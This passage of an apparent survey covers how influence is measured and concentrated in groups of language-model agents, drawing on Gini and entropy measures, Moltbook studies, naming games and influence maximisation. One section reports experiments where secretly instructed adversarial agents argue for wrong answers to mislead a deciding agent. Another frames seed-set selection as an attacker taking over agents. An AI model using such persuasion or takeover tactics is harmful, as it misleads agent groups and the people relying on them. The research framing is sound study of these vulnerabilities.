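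Researchers can correct a small panel's results by multiplying every account's share by the same number if the measure is linear, meaning that it is an average of separate scores for each account. Leaving out some accounts then changes the remaining shares by the same factor. In a nonlinear measure, an account's contribution can depend on which others are present, so a single factor may not correct every share.

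For example, suppose three agents have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the measure adds up the products of each pair. The total is $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$. We split each product equally between its two agents, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A panel with only the first and third agents has one product, so each gets 50%. To recover their shares in the full group, we would have to multiply the first agent's share by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8.

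*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* proves that a single rescaling factor always works for linear measures but fails for some nonlinear ones. In panels of highly visible Bluesky accounts, the best possible factor still left a mismatch of 10–30% for heat and about 90% for the variance of the accounts' activity. With random panels, the mismatch for variance was only about 5% with 100 accounts and 0.2% with 100,000. Using a representative sample can therefore largely prevent this error, which can't be removed by rescaling results from a biased sample.

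## Measuring how concentrated influence is

Lists of scores are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, so researchers often reduce each list to one number that measures how unequal the scores are. They use several such measures, which can give different results for which of two groups has more concentrated influence.

### Four measures and an example

Suppose five agents have influence weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

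The *top-k share* is the combined share of the $k$ highest-scoring agents. Here, the top-1 share is 0.6 and the top-2 share is 0.7.

The *Gini coefficient* compares every pair of agents. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share and $n$ is the number of agents, then

$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\sum_j |p_i - p_j|.$$

The first agent's share differs from each of the other four by 0.5, and those four shares are equal. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals $8 \times 0.5 = 4$, and the Gini coefficient is $4/10 = 0.4$. Its maximum, when one agent has all the influence, is $(n-1)/n$, or 0.8 for five agents.

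The *effective number of agents* is $1/\sum_i p_i^2 = 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5$. If the agents start with independent errors of similar size, this group's final estimate is about as accurate as a plain average of two or three agents' estimates.

*Normalised entropy* is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which comes to 0.76 here. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it is lower when influence is more concentrated.

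The table compares this group with two others.

| Influence weights | Top share | Gini | Effective number | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus five agents with none | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.68 |

Adding five agents with no influence leaves the top share and the effective number unchanged, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.7. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the agents have any influence and the Gini coefficient among them is $G$, the coefficient for the whole group is $1 - f(1-G)$. Two studies of the same network can therefore report very different Gini coefficients if only one counts silent accounts.

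The group in which three agents share all the influence has the same Gini coefficient as the original five, even though no agent in it has a majority. The other measures differ on which group is more concentrated. The original group is more concentrated by effective number, which squares the shares and so depends mostly on the largest. An agent with a weight of 0.6 keeps the effective number below $1/0.36$, or about 2.8, however many other agents there are. The group with three influential agents is more concentrated by entropy, which is more sensitive to small shares and so falls further when two agents have nothing.

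Some researchers also use entropy to calculate an effective number, which gives 3.4 for the original five agents instead of 2.5. For 118 discussion topics on Moltbook, *Let There Be Claws* reports an effective number of 70.6 using entropy and 42.2 using squared shares. An effective number is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which formula they used.

The top share and the effective number detect a single dominant agent better than the Gini coefficient does. For example, Golub and Jackson's condition for a large group to reach the truth is that the largest influence weight shrinks to zero as the group grows. The Gini coefficient cannot test this. If half of a very large group shares all the influence equally, the coefficient is 0.5, yet no agent has a noticeable weight.

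### Negative scores

Influence weights in the averaging models are never negative, but Shapley values can be. Suppose three agents change a group's success rate by +50, +40 and −40 percentage points, for a total of +50. Dividing by the total gives shares of 1, 0.8 and −0.8. The top two agents have 180% of the credit, the Gini coefficient is 1.2, and the effective number is 0.44, less than one agent. Entropy is undefined because it requires the logarithm of a negative number. If the effects cancelled exactly, the total would be zero and the shares themselves would be undefined.

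Ignoring the signs, as Lu and colleagues did when they compared interventions, makes the calculation possible. But in this example it gives a normalised entropy of 0.99, as if the three agents played nearly equal parts, even though one undoes most of what another achieves. It is safer to measure the concentration of helpful and harmful effects separately.

### Concentration of contributions

All four formulas work for anything that can be divided into shares, including messages, followers and votes. They measure the concentration of influence only if the shares are shares of influence. The first thing to check about any published figure is therefore what was divided into shares. For groups of language models, it is usually activity or attention.

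Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, measured activity in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and other reasoning tasks. The agents had the same model (mostly GPT-4o-mini), basic prompt and tools. They counted each intermediate result as a "claim" and measured an agent's share of the activity by its share of the claims.

As groups grew from 8 to 512 agents, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and the effective number of agents fell from 88% of the group's size to 64%. Concentration clearly increased, but "elites" is a strong word for it, since in the largest groups the top tenth of agents produced 29% of the claims and the effective number was still about 328. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives no formula for the effective number, and it lists a "top-1" share of 4% for groups of eight, where the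 largest agent's share must be at least 12.5%.

The proposed cause is a rich-get-richer process. When an agent chooses which claim to work on next, the probability that it picks claim $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}},$$

where $x_i$ is the number of later steps that have already built on or disputed that claim. If $\beta$ is zero, every claim is equally likely. If $\beta$ is one, a claim with 32 follow-ups is 32 times as likely to be chosen as a claim with one. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.16, which makes it only 1.7 times as likely. Venkatesh and Cui argue that agents whose claims attract early follow-ups get drawn into repeated rounds of revision and so end up producing more claims themselves.

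Two of their findings fit this explanation. The top tenth's share was larger in conditions with a higher $\beta$ (correlation 0.97). The top tenth produced 32% of the claims in fully connected groups, as much as in stars and well above the 17% in chains. All agents in a fully connected group have the same position, so position can't explain the inequality there.

But good claims could attract more follow-ups both early and late even if agents ignored popularity. Some of the inequality could also be due to chance. If eight equally active agents averaged six claims each, random variation alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.20. For 512 agents averaging two claims each, it would be about 0.39. The study compares agents' shares with perfect equality, not with the inequality expected from chance, so some of the increase could be due to agents in larger groups producing fewer claims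 each.

The study also counts what agents produced rather than its effect. An agent that writes a draft and revises it five times has six claims, while one that merges three colleagues' work into the final answer has one. When software made agents merge competing claims after too many had built up, concentration fell and success rates rose by a relative 2–12%. The merging may have raised success rates directly, so this isn't good evidence that concentration had been lowering them.

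### Concentration of outcomes

An experiment can separate an option's appeal from its accumulated popularity by hiding the popularity from some agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did this by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs.

The researchers tested 13 models on 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For every model, one population of 1,440 agents saw nothing about earlier choices. Eight separate populations of 720 agents each saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight more saw these counts with the most recommended songs listed first. The table gives the average Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of all recommendations.

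| Models | No counts | Counts shown | Counts shown, songs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| 5 reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| 8 other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

Showing the counts raised inequality for every model except GPT-5 nano, and showing them in ranked order raised it for all 13. In the original experiment with people, these two displays raised the inequality coefficient by 0.153 and 0.311. The increases were smaller for reasoning models than for people, and larger for the other models. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the models only read lyrics.

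These figures measure inequality among songs. The agents had nearly equal roles, since each assessed four songs and could add at most one recommendation to each. A group's choices can therefore become very concentrated even when no agent is more active or better connected than the rest.

Agents that chose early had more influence. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same population. When songs were ranked, these early shares predicted later popularity better than shares without social influence did for all 13 models. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between early and later shares was 0.998, compared with 0.118 between shares with and without social influence. The Gini coefficient cannot detect this effect, because two populations can be equally unequal and have different winning songs. The researchers therefore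 also measured how much each song's share varied between populations that started out the same, and found that it varied more under social influence for every model.

More capable models were less susceptible. With ranked songs, models' scores on a general capability index correlated at −0.85 with how far their populations departed from their independent choices.

### A deployed agent economy

Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, audited AITRAP, a public platform where agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. It had 22 agents, each running a different language model. The first author created the platform, which gave the researchers full access to its data but was also a conflict of interest.

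The Gini coefficient was 0.745 for the number of steps each agent had added and about 0.58 for the platform's own activity score. With only 22 agents, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.57 to 0.84 for steps and 0.41 to 0.72 for the score. These intervals matter for predicting what would happen on a similar platform, but the coefficients describe these agents in that week without sampling error.

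The two counts rank agents very differently. One agent had added 8 steps and scored 7,782, while another had added 3,533 steps and scored 178. The score seems to depend heavily on how often other agents extend an agent's steps, so it is probably closer to a measure of influence. But the platform paid agents for some of these extensions, so they could have extended a step for the reward rather than for its content.

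The choice of $k$ also mattered. Between 19 and 25 October 2026, the top four agents' share of the activity score fell from 97.2% to 49.4%. The top ten still had 92–93% at the end, a fall of at most eight points, so anyone following only the top ten would have missed most of the change. Lei and Lei give no Gini coefficient for 19 October, but if all 22 agents were already taking part, a 97.2% share for four of them implies a value of at least 0.79. The platform changed its taxes, its rewards and the way some agents chose their actions at about the same time, so we can't tell from the data which change was responsible.

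The result also depends on what counts as one agent. Treating some of the 22 as belonging to the same entity raised the top-four share on 25 October from 49.4% to 56.7% and the Gini coefficient of the score to 0.625.

### Inequality on Moltbook

Studies of Moltbook report similarly high Gini coefficients for activity, which means that a small minority of accounts writes most of the content. *Let There Be Claws* reports 0.861 for posts and comments together in Moltbook's first 12 days. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports 0.84 for activity in five topic areas, compared with 0.47 on Reddit, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports 0.839.

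Coefficients calculated separately for posts and comments depend more on which accounts are included. *Let There Be Claws* reports 0.926 for comments and 0.601 for posts. The paper's breakdown of how often accounts posted fits 0.601 only if the calculation includes the 4,891 accounts that commented but never posted. Among accounts with at least one post, the coefficient would be about 0.41.

Attention looks far more concentrated than activity, but a few accounts cause most of the difference. The coefficient for upvotes received was 0.992, and the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. One post received 886,840. Removing 16 accounts lowered the coefficient to 0.837, about the same as for activity.

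Attention was much less concentrated when measured by interactions instead of upvotes. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

Other figures for the site measure different things, though they can look comparable. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. This measures inequality among posts, which can differ from inequality among agents because one agent can write both popular and ignored posts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) calculates a Gini coefficient for how each agent divides its comments among communities. A high value means an agent comments mostly in a few communities, not that it dominates them.

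*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that a small minority of agents had most of the followers, but that being more active did little to attract them. Follower and upvote counts don't show whether an agent changed what others did, so it is still unknown how concentrated actual influence is on Moltbook.

Counting accounts may also hide some concentration, because one person can run many of them. Among the 100 best-connected accounts in *Let There Be Claws*, 14 promoted the same cryptocurrency and formed a tight cluster. If one operator controls all 14, they could act as a single agent, but an account-level Gini coefficient would count them separately. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset of the site's accounts and posts. It has a field for the owner's handle on X, which researchers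 could use to group accounts by owner and recalculate the coefficient.

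## What makes an agent influential

Except for those based on voting rules or network position, the methods described so far need a record of the group at work, and often reruns too. A developer assembling a new group has neither, but does know each agent's model and instructions. If these traits predicted influence, the developer would know which agents to watch before running the group.

### Larger models in a game with no right answer

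The label-passing experiment by Minegishi and colleagues isolates the effect of an agent's model. In the main version, the population has 24 agents, eight running each of three models from one family. Each agent remembers the last 20 labels it has heard, and its memory starts filled with its own model's label. In each interaction, software picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker reads its memory and names one of the three labels, and the listener stores that label in place of its oldest one. The prompt doesn't mention agreement or rewards. Because the labels are meaningless and agents can say nothing else, an agent can't spread its label by being right or arguing well.

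The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven families: two generations of Qwen (2.5 and 3.5), two of GPT (4.1 and 5), Claude 5, Gemini and Gemma 4. The strongest model's label won most often in all seven, and the weakest model's label won least often. The largest Gemma 4 model's label won 78% of trials, compared with 33% by chance. In populations with only two models, the stronger model's label won 67% of trials for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5.

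The size of the advantage depends on how much the agents remember. In a separate set of Gemma 4 trials, the largest model's label won 42% of the time when agents remembered six labels and 83% when they remembered 20. Each figure comes from only 36 trials, but the largest model also came first in all 16 combinations of population size and memory length.

No model clearly won when the researchers mixed similar-sized models from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a model dominates only when there is a substantial gap in size or capability. But models of similar size can differ in capability. Gemma 4 31B scores 85% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69%, yet they won about equally often. Size may therefore be a better predictor than capability in this game,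 though one mixture of models is weak evidence.

### Assertion strength

If every agent named each label exactly as often as it appeared in its memory, the labels' shares would change only by chance. A population moves steadily towards agreement when agents exaggerate, naming the commonest label in their memory more often than its share. Minegishi and colleagues call the degree of exaggeration a model's *assertion strength*, $w$. If label $k$ has a share $m_k$ of an agent's memory, the agent names it with probability

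$$x_k = m_k\Big[1 + w\Big(m_k - \sum_l m_l^2\Big)\Big].$$

Suppose 60% of an agent's memory is one label and 40% is another. With $w = 0$, the agent names the first label 60% of the time. With $w = 2.52$ this rises to 72%, and with $w = 3.44$ to 77%. An agent with a high assertion strength therefore keeps repeating its majority label even after it has heard quite a few others. (A completely stubborn agent is the extreme case.)

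The researchers estimated $w$ for the three open-weight families from the labels that agents named during the trials.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Assertion strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.2% | 3.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 82.6% | 3.19 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.4% | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 86.7% | 2.91 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 85.3% | 1.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 82.5% | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69.0% | 3.01 |
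| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.7% | 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.3% | 0.80 |

They then describe the population as a ball rolling downhill. The height of the landscape, which they call its energy, is

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k\,\bar{x}_k^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is label $k$'s average probability across all the agents, and $w_k$ is the assertion strength of the model that started with it. When every agent names label $k$, the energy is $-w_k/2$, so agreement on the most assertive model's label is the lowest point. For Gemma 4, the three low points are at −1.72, −1.59 and −1.26. The ball is more likely to end in the deepest valley, but randomness in the conversations can still push it into another one.

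Within each family, the assertion strengths and win rates followed the same order. The landscape also predicted how the labels' shares would change from one round to the next, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. However, the researchers estimated $w$ from the same trials they used it to explain, so this is a consistency check, not a forecast.

A bigger problem is that the formula ties each label to the model that started with it. As labels spread, a highly assertive model will push whatever label fills its memory, even if another model started with it. A version of the formula that accounts for this gave a better description of the 7–9% of trials that the smallest model won, but it made all the valleys equally deep, so it no longer predicted a winner. The same method also failed to separate the large and medium models in the families available only through an API. Assertion strength therefore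 describes these agents' behavior well, but it only partly explains why the larger model wins.

Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that assertion strength comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Larger models are generally better at this, but the researchers did not measure in-context learning separately. General ability alone does not seem to explain assertion strength, since the table shows that Qwen 3.5 9B has a much higher exam score than Gemma 4 E4B but less than a tenth of its assertion strength.

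A developer would want to measure assertion strength before running a group, but the researchers leave this as an open question. They gave 18 models made-up memories, outside any population, and recorded how often each model gave each label. A natural next test would be to estimate $w$ from such answers and use it to predict new trials.

### Confidence when there is a right answer

Most groups work on questions where some answers are better than others. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents that ran on the same model and read one another's messages for five rounds. The agents answered multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for every option. The researchers fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to each question separately, so an agent's influence weight could differ from question to question. The weights varied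 widely, and one or a few agents usually had most of the influence. The paper compares this to a "mixture of experts", a system that sends each question to whichever component should handle it best.

The researchers calculated an agent's confidence as one minus the normalised entropy of the probabilities it gave to the options in its first answer, before any discussion. With four options, an agent that gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others has a confidence of 0.88, while an agent that gives 40% to one and 20% to each of the others has a confidence of 0.04. *Relative confidence* is an agent's confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent in the group.

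Relative confidence predicted influence better than confidence alone. Agreement with the group's average first answer also helped predict influence, as did the role in an agent's prompt, such as doctor, mathematician or careless student. A statistical model using all the measured traits correctly predicted whether an agent would be the most influential in its group about 90% of the time. Always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time, because only one agent in five is the most influential. One of the traits was the probability an agent gave to the correct answer. In practice the correct answer would be unknown, so a real forecast would probably be less accurate.

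The link with confidence also comes partly from the method, since the Friedkin–Johnsen model can only average the agents' first opinions. If everyone ends up 95% sure of an answer and only one agent started out that sure, the model can reproduce the result only by giving that agent nearly all the influence, even if the others became more confident by reconsidering. Similarly, Bause and colleagues found that the most stubborn agents had the most influence, but an agent with no stubbornness has an influence weight of zero by definition when other agents are stubborn. A better test would change how confident an agent sounds while keeping its argument the same.

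Confidence is useful as a guide only if confident agents tend to be right. The paper works out how often they need to be. Suppose one of five agents gives 95% to the correct option, and the other four have no idea and give 25% to each of four options. A plain average gives the correct option 39%. If the group instead follows one agent, and picks an uninformed one with probability $\delta$, it has a lower expected squared error than the average when

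$$\delta < \frac{(1-0.39)^2-(1-0.95)^2}{(1-0.25)^2-(1-0.95)^2} \approx 0.66.$$

The group therefore needs to pick the informed agent only about a third of the time. That threshold is low, but the example assumes that uninformed agents admit they don't know. Following an agent that is confidently wrong would do much more harm.

In the experiments, more confident agents tended to be more competent, and more competent agents tended to have more influence, but stubbornness was more closely tied to influence than competence was. On MMLU-Pro, discussion beat a plain average of the first answers in all 12 combinations of model and prompt style, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, discussion did better in five combinations, worse in six and the same in one.

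### Agents that choose whom to work with

All the agents in those groups read one another's messages. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents decide how much to communicate with each other while they answered questions or debated. Each network started with four agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step, software chose several pairs of agents, and one agent in each pair wrote a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it. The second agent could decline, or it could accept and decide how many tokens, how many rounds and how much reasoning effort to allow.

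Each network in the study had two types of agent. The study measured a type's influence as the communication it supplied divided by the communication it received, which is similar to the measure in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026). A type that supplies 60% of all communication and receives 40% scores 1.5, and the other type scores 0.67.

When the types differed only in their model, agents on the stronger model usually had more influence. This held for GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, for Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against one with 8 billion. When every agent ran on the same model, "Explainers" had more influence than "Verifiers", and "Proponents" had more than "Opponents". Explainers and Proponents generally kept their lead even when they ran on the weaker Gemini model and the other agents ran on the stronger one. Zhang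 and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. Explainers are meant to supply information and Verifiers to check it, so a measure that divides information supplied by information received favours Explainers. A Verifier could score low and still decide which answers the group keeps. Each agent's prompt also included the name of the model its potential partner ran on, so GPT-4.1 may have gained from its name as well as its writing. The software was more likely to offer partners of a type that already had a large share of the communication, so an early lead could grow even if the agents ignored popularity.

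The researchers then kept the finished networks unchanged and ran them for five more rounds on 50 questions. Correct answers spread when the central agents were reliable, and false claims spread when those agents were unreliable. Every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the test doesn't show what happens when weaker models hold the central positions.

### Attention without agreement

An agent can also become central by provoking the others. In *The Spiral of Attention*, Covas ran 32 discussions with 1,152 messages that could count as replies. Some groups included a "Cynic", which was emotionally negative, or a "Contrarian", which raised logical objections. The Cynic received 60.8% of the replies and the Contrarian 34.4%, compared with the 25% each agent would have received in an even split. Replies were distributed less evenly in groups with the Cynic (Gini coefficient 0.385) or the Contrarian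 (0.118) than in control groups (0.026).

The other agents responded to the Cynic's views without adopting them, yet any centrality measure based on replies would have ranked the Cynic first. The Cynic may still have affected the outcome, since a group that directs most of its replies at one member has less time for everything else. Counting replies can't show whether the group missed a better idea as a result.

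The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* examined almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook. Negative posts received many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but the replies were most often neutral. There was also little evidence that negativity spread from one day to the next.

### Persuading a single decision-maker

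Measuring how often an agent changes another agent's decision avoids this confusion between attention and influence. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the opinions of five peers and then answer a question with a known answer. Some of the peers were adversaries, secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The deciding agent read each opinion once and could not question its peers. The experiments varied the number of adversaries, the model they ran on, and the length and style of their arguments.

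The number of adversaries had the largest effect. Most models stayed accurate against one or two, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five peers argued for a wrong answer. With five adversaries, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. An agent's influence therefore depends on how many others argue for the same answer, which a developer can't tell from the agent's own traits.

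More capable adversaries misled the deciding agent more. With three adversaries, Qwen2.5 14B was more misleading than Qwen2.5 7B, and GPT-4o was more misleading than GPT-4o mini. On several tasks, however, Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen-based agents more than GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments more persuasive when they come from a model similar to their own. If so, the ranking of models by influence will depend on which model is being persuaded.

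The length of an adversary's argument mattered even when there was only one adversary. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by about 3–4 percentage points on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions where the text gave the answer, but hardly any where the right response was that the text didn't say. A three-paragraph argument can contain more reasons than a one-sentence argument, so these figures measure the effect of extra content as well as extra words.

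Qwen2.5 14B was harder for weak adversaries to mislead than Qwen2.5 7B, but more susceptible to persuasive styles. Appeals to credibility, logic or emotion did not make adversaries more persuasive to the 7B model, and sometimes made them less so. On MMLU-Pro, appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy the most. On BBQ, all three styles lowered its accuracy, by up to 7 points, when the text did not contain the answer, but none worked when the text gave the answer.

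### Which traits predict influence, and whether it follows accuracy

These studies use "influence" to mean different things. Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured communication, Covas measured replies, and Bause and colleagues inferred influence from conversation records. Only the naming game and the experiments by Ko and colleagues changed a trait and then measured what the group or its decision-maker chose, so they are the best evidence about who steers the outcome.

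In both, a larger model from the same family had more influence, so relative size is a reasonable first guess when a group mixes models from one family. It is a poor guide across families or when size differences are small, and it can't rank agents that all run on the same model. For those agents, an agent's confidence in its first answer is the most promising predictor on questions with a right answer, though the evidence is only correlational. Roles affect who supplies information, and a hostile tone attracts replies, but neither result shows that the agent changes the group's conclusion.

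Influence is only loosely related to accuracy. On the maths questions studied by El and colleagues, neighbours with the correct answer influenced an agent somewhat more than those with an incorrect one, and the gains on MMLU-Pro also suggest that discussion tends to favour better answers. But stronger models also won the naming game, which has no correct answer, and stronger adversaries were more persuasive than weaker ones when arguing for wrong answers. Greater capability seems to make an agent more influential whether or not it is right, so using the best model for an important role also increases the damage it could do if mistaken or hostile.

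## Finding the smallest set of agents that can move a group

Scores for individual agents don't show which few of them would have the most influence together. Suppose an attacker can take over two agents. Agent X's messages reach agents 1–6, Y's reach 1–5, and Z's reach 7–9. X and Y have the largest audiences, but X already reaches every agent that Y does, so together they reach only six agents. X and Z together reach all nine.

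### Influence maximisation

Computer scientists call this problem *influence maximisation*. The task is to choose a fixed number of agents, called the seed set, so that an idea starting with them spreads as far as possible. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied it for viral marketing in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), using two models of how ideas spread.

In the *independent-cascade model*, an agent that has just adopted the idea gets one chance to convince each neighbour, and each link has its own probability of success. In the *linear-threshold model*, each agent gives its neighbours weights that sum to at most one. The agent adopts the idea once the total weight of the neighbours that have adopted it reaches the agent's threshold, a random number between zero and one.

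The problem is NP-hard in both models, so no known algorithm finds the best seed set in every large network in a reasonable time. A simple *greedy algorithm* comes close to the best set. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the agent that increases the expected spread the most. In the example, it first picks X, which adds six agents. It then picks Z, which adds three, because Y would add none.

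The algorithm works well because of diminishing returns. If $\sigma(S)$ is the expected spread from seed set $S$, and $T$ contains every agent in $S$ and possibly more, then for any other agent $v$

$$\sigma(S\cup\{v\})-\sigma(S)\;\ge\;\sigma(T\cup\{v\})-\sigma(T).$$

To prove this for the independent-cascade model, Kempe and colleagues imagine settling in advance which links will succeed. Each seed then reaches a fixed set of agents, as X, Y and Z do. A new seed adds only the agents that no earlier seed reaches, and the number of these can't increase as the seed set grows.

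Suppose the best possible seed set has $k$ agents. Adding all of them to the greedy algorithm's current choices would close the whole gap to the best spread. By diminishing returns, at least one of them would close $1/k$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ choices, the algorithm has therefore achieved at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of the best spread, the guarantee given in *Limitations of Greed* (2020). This is 75% for two seeds and falls towards $1-1/e$, or about 63%, for large seed sets. (Estimating the spread by simulation lowers the guarantee very slightly.)

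The same argument helps find the smallest set. If some set of $k$ agents can reach a given number of others, $3k$ agents chosen greedily will reach at least 95% as many.

The greedy algorithm can also do better than choosing agents by centrality. According to *How to Maximize the Spread of Social Influence* (2018), on a network of 10,748 nodes under the linear-threshold model, the greedy algorithm beat choosing the nodes with the most links by 18% and choosing the most central nodes by 40%.

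It is sometimes better to reach the same agents again than to reach new ones. Suppose each message convinces a reader with probability $p$. After X, adding Z convinces $3p$ more agents on average, while adding Y convinces $5p(1-p)$, since Y can still convince the readers that X did not. Y is better if $p$ is below 0.4. Unlike a rule that always spreads seeds out, the greedy algorithm takes this into account.

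### When one source is not enough

Now suppose that an agent adopts an idea only after hearing it from two sources. X and Y together convince agents 1–5, while X and Z convince nobody. Y alone convinces nobody, but adds five agents once X is in the seed set. Returns are now increasing, so the proof of the guarantee no longer works.

The greedy algorithm can fail completely here. No first choice gains anything, so the algorithm chooses arbitrarily. If it chooses Z, no second choice will convince anyone, even though the best pair convinces five agents.

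In the linear-threshold model an agent may also need several sources, but the guarantee still holds because the thresholds are random. If an agent gives two sources a weight of 0.5 each, the first has a 50% chance of moving it alone, and adding the second raises the chance to 100%. With a fixed threshold of 0.6, the first source alone never moves the agent, but both together always do. Kempe and colleagues show that when every agent has a fixed threshold such as one half, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread, unless P = NP.

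*On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* proves that if thresholds are random and neighbours' influence on each agent has diminishing returns, the whole spread does too, so it is enough to check individual agents. Newer methods such as those in *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) still assume diminishing returns. Whether they suit a group of language models therefore depends on how an agent responds as more of its contacts adopt an idea.

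### How agents respond to their contacts

Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured this response directly in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They told an agent running on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, how many of the accounts it followed supported a post, and asked whether it would share the post. They used four short political posts and repeated each question 200 times.

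How often an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. The table shows how much support made an agent more likely than not to share a post, with ranges covering the four posts.

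| Accounts followed | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

For most of these agents, the first few contacts to share a post have almost no effect, but later ones have a large effect. This breaks the assumption of diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. The post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun was an exception. An agent with three contacts shared it 82% of the time after only one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. The best seed set in a group can therefore depend on what the seeds are spreading.

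Baumann and Starnini then ran networks of 1,000 agents, starting from randomly chosen seeds. They asked an agent again each time another of its contacts shared the post. The measured responses closely predicted the size of these cascades, although two posts spread slightly earlier than expected. In networks with hubs, 6–15% of the agents had to be seeds for a post to reach half the group.

Predictions were much worse when they didn't account for how the response varied with the number of contacts. In the networks with hubs, using one average response for all agents changed the predicted reach by 17–38 percentage points on average, wrongly implying that a post would spread widely from almost no seeds. For the gun post on a sparse network, using the average response instead failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the agents. No correction based on the network alone can fix these errors,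 because they also depend on the post.

Measuring the full response took about two million queries per post. The results also come from one model and one prompt, which told agents to maximise engagement. The agents saw a count of supporters but none of their arguments, and an agent that can read a good argument may need only one source to be persuaded.

### Overturning an established convention

In those cascades, agents that shared a post could not take it back, and nothing competed with it. A group that has already agreed on something may be harder to change. A *committed minority* is a subgroup that promotes one option whatever the others do, and the *critical mass* is the smallest committed minority that can overturn an established convention.

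Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured the critical mass for four models. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each named one of two letters at the same time, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their most recent interactions. The researchers filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added agents that always named the other.

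One letter was "strong", meaning that groups starting with empty memories settled on it more often. The table gives the number of committed agents needed to overturn each convention.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong letter | To overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
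| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

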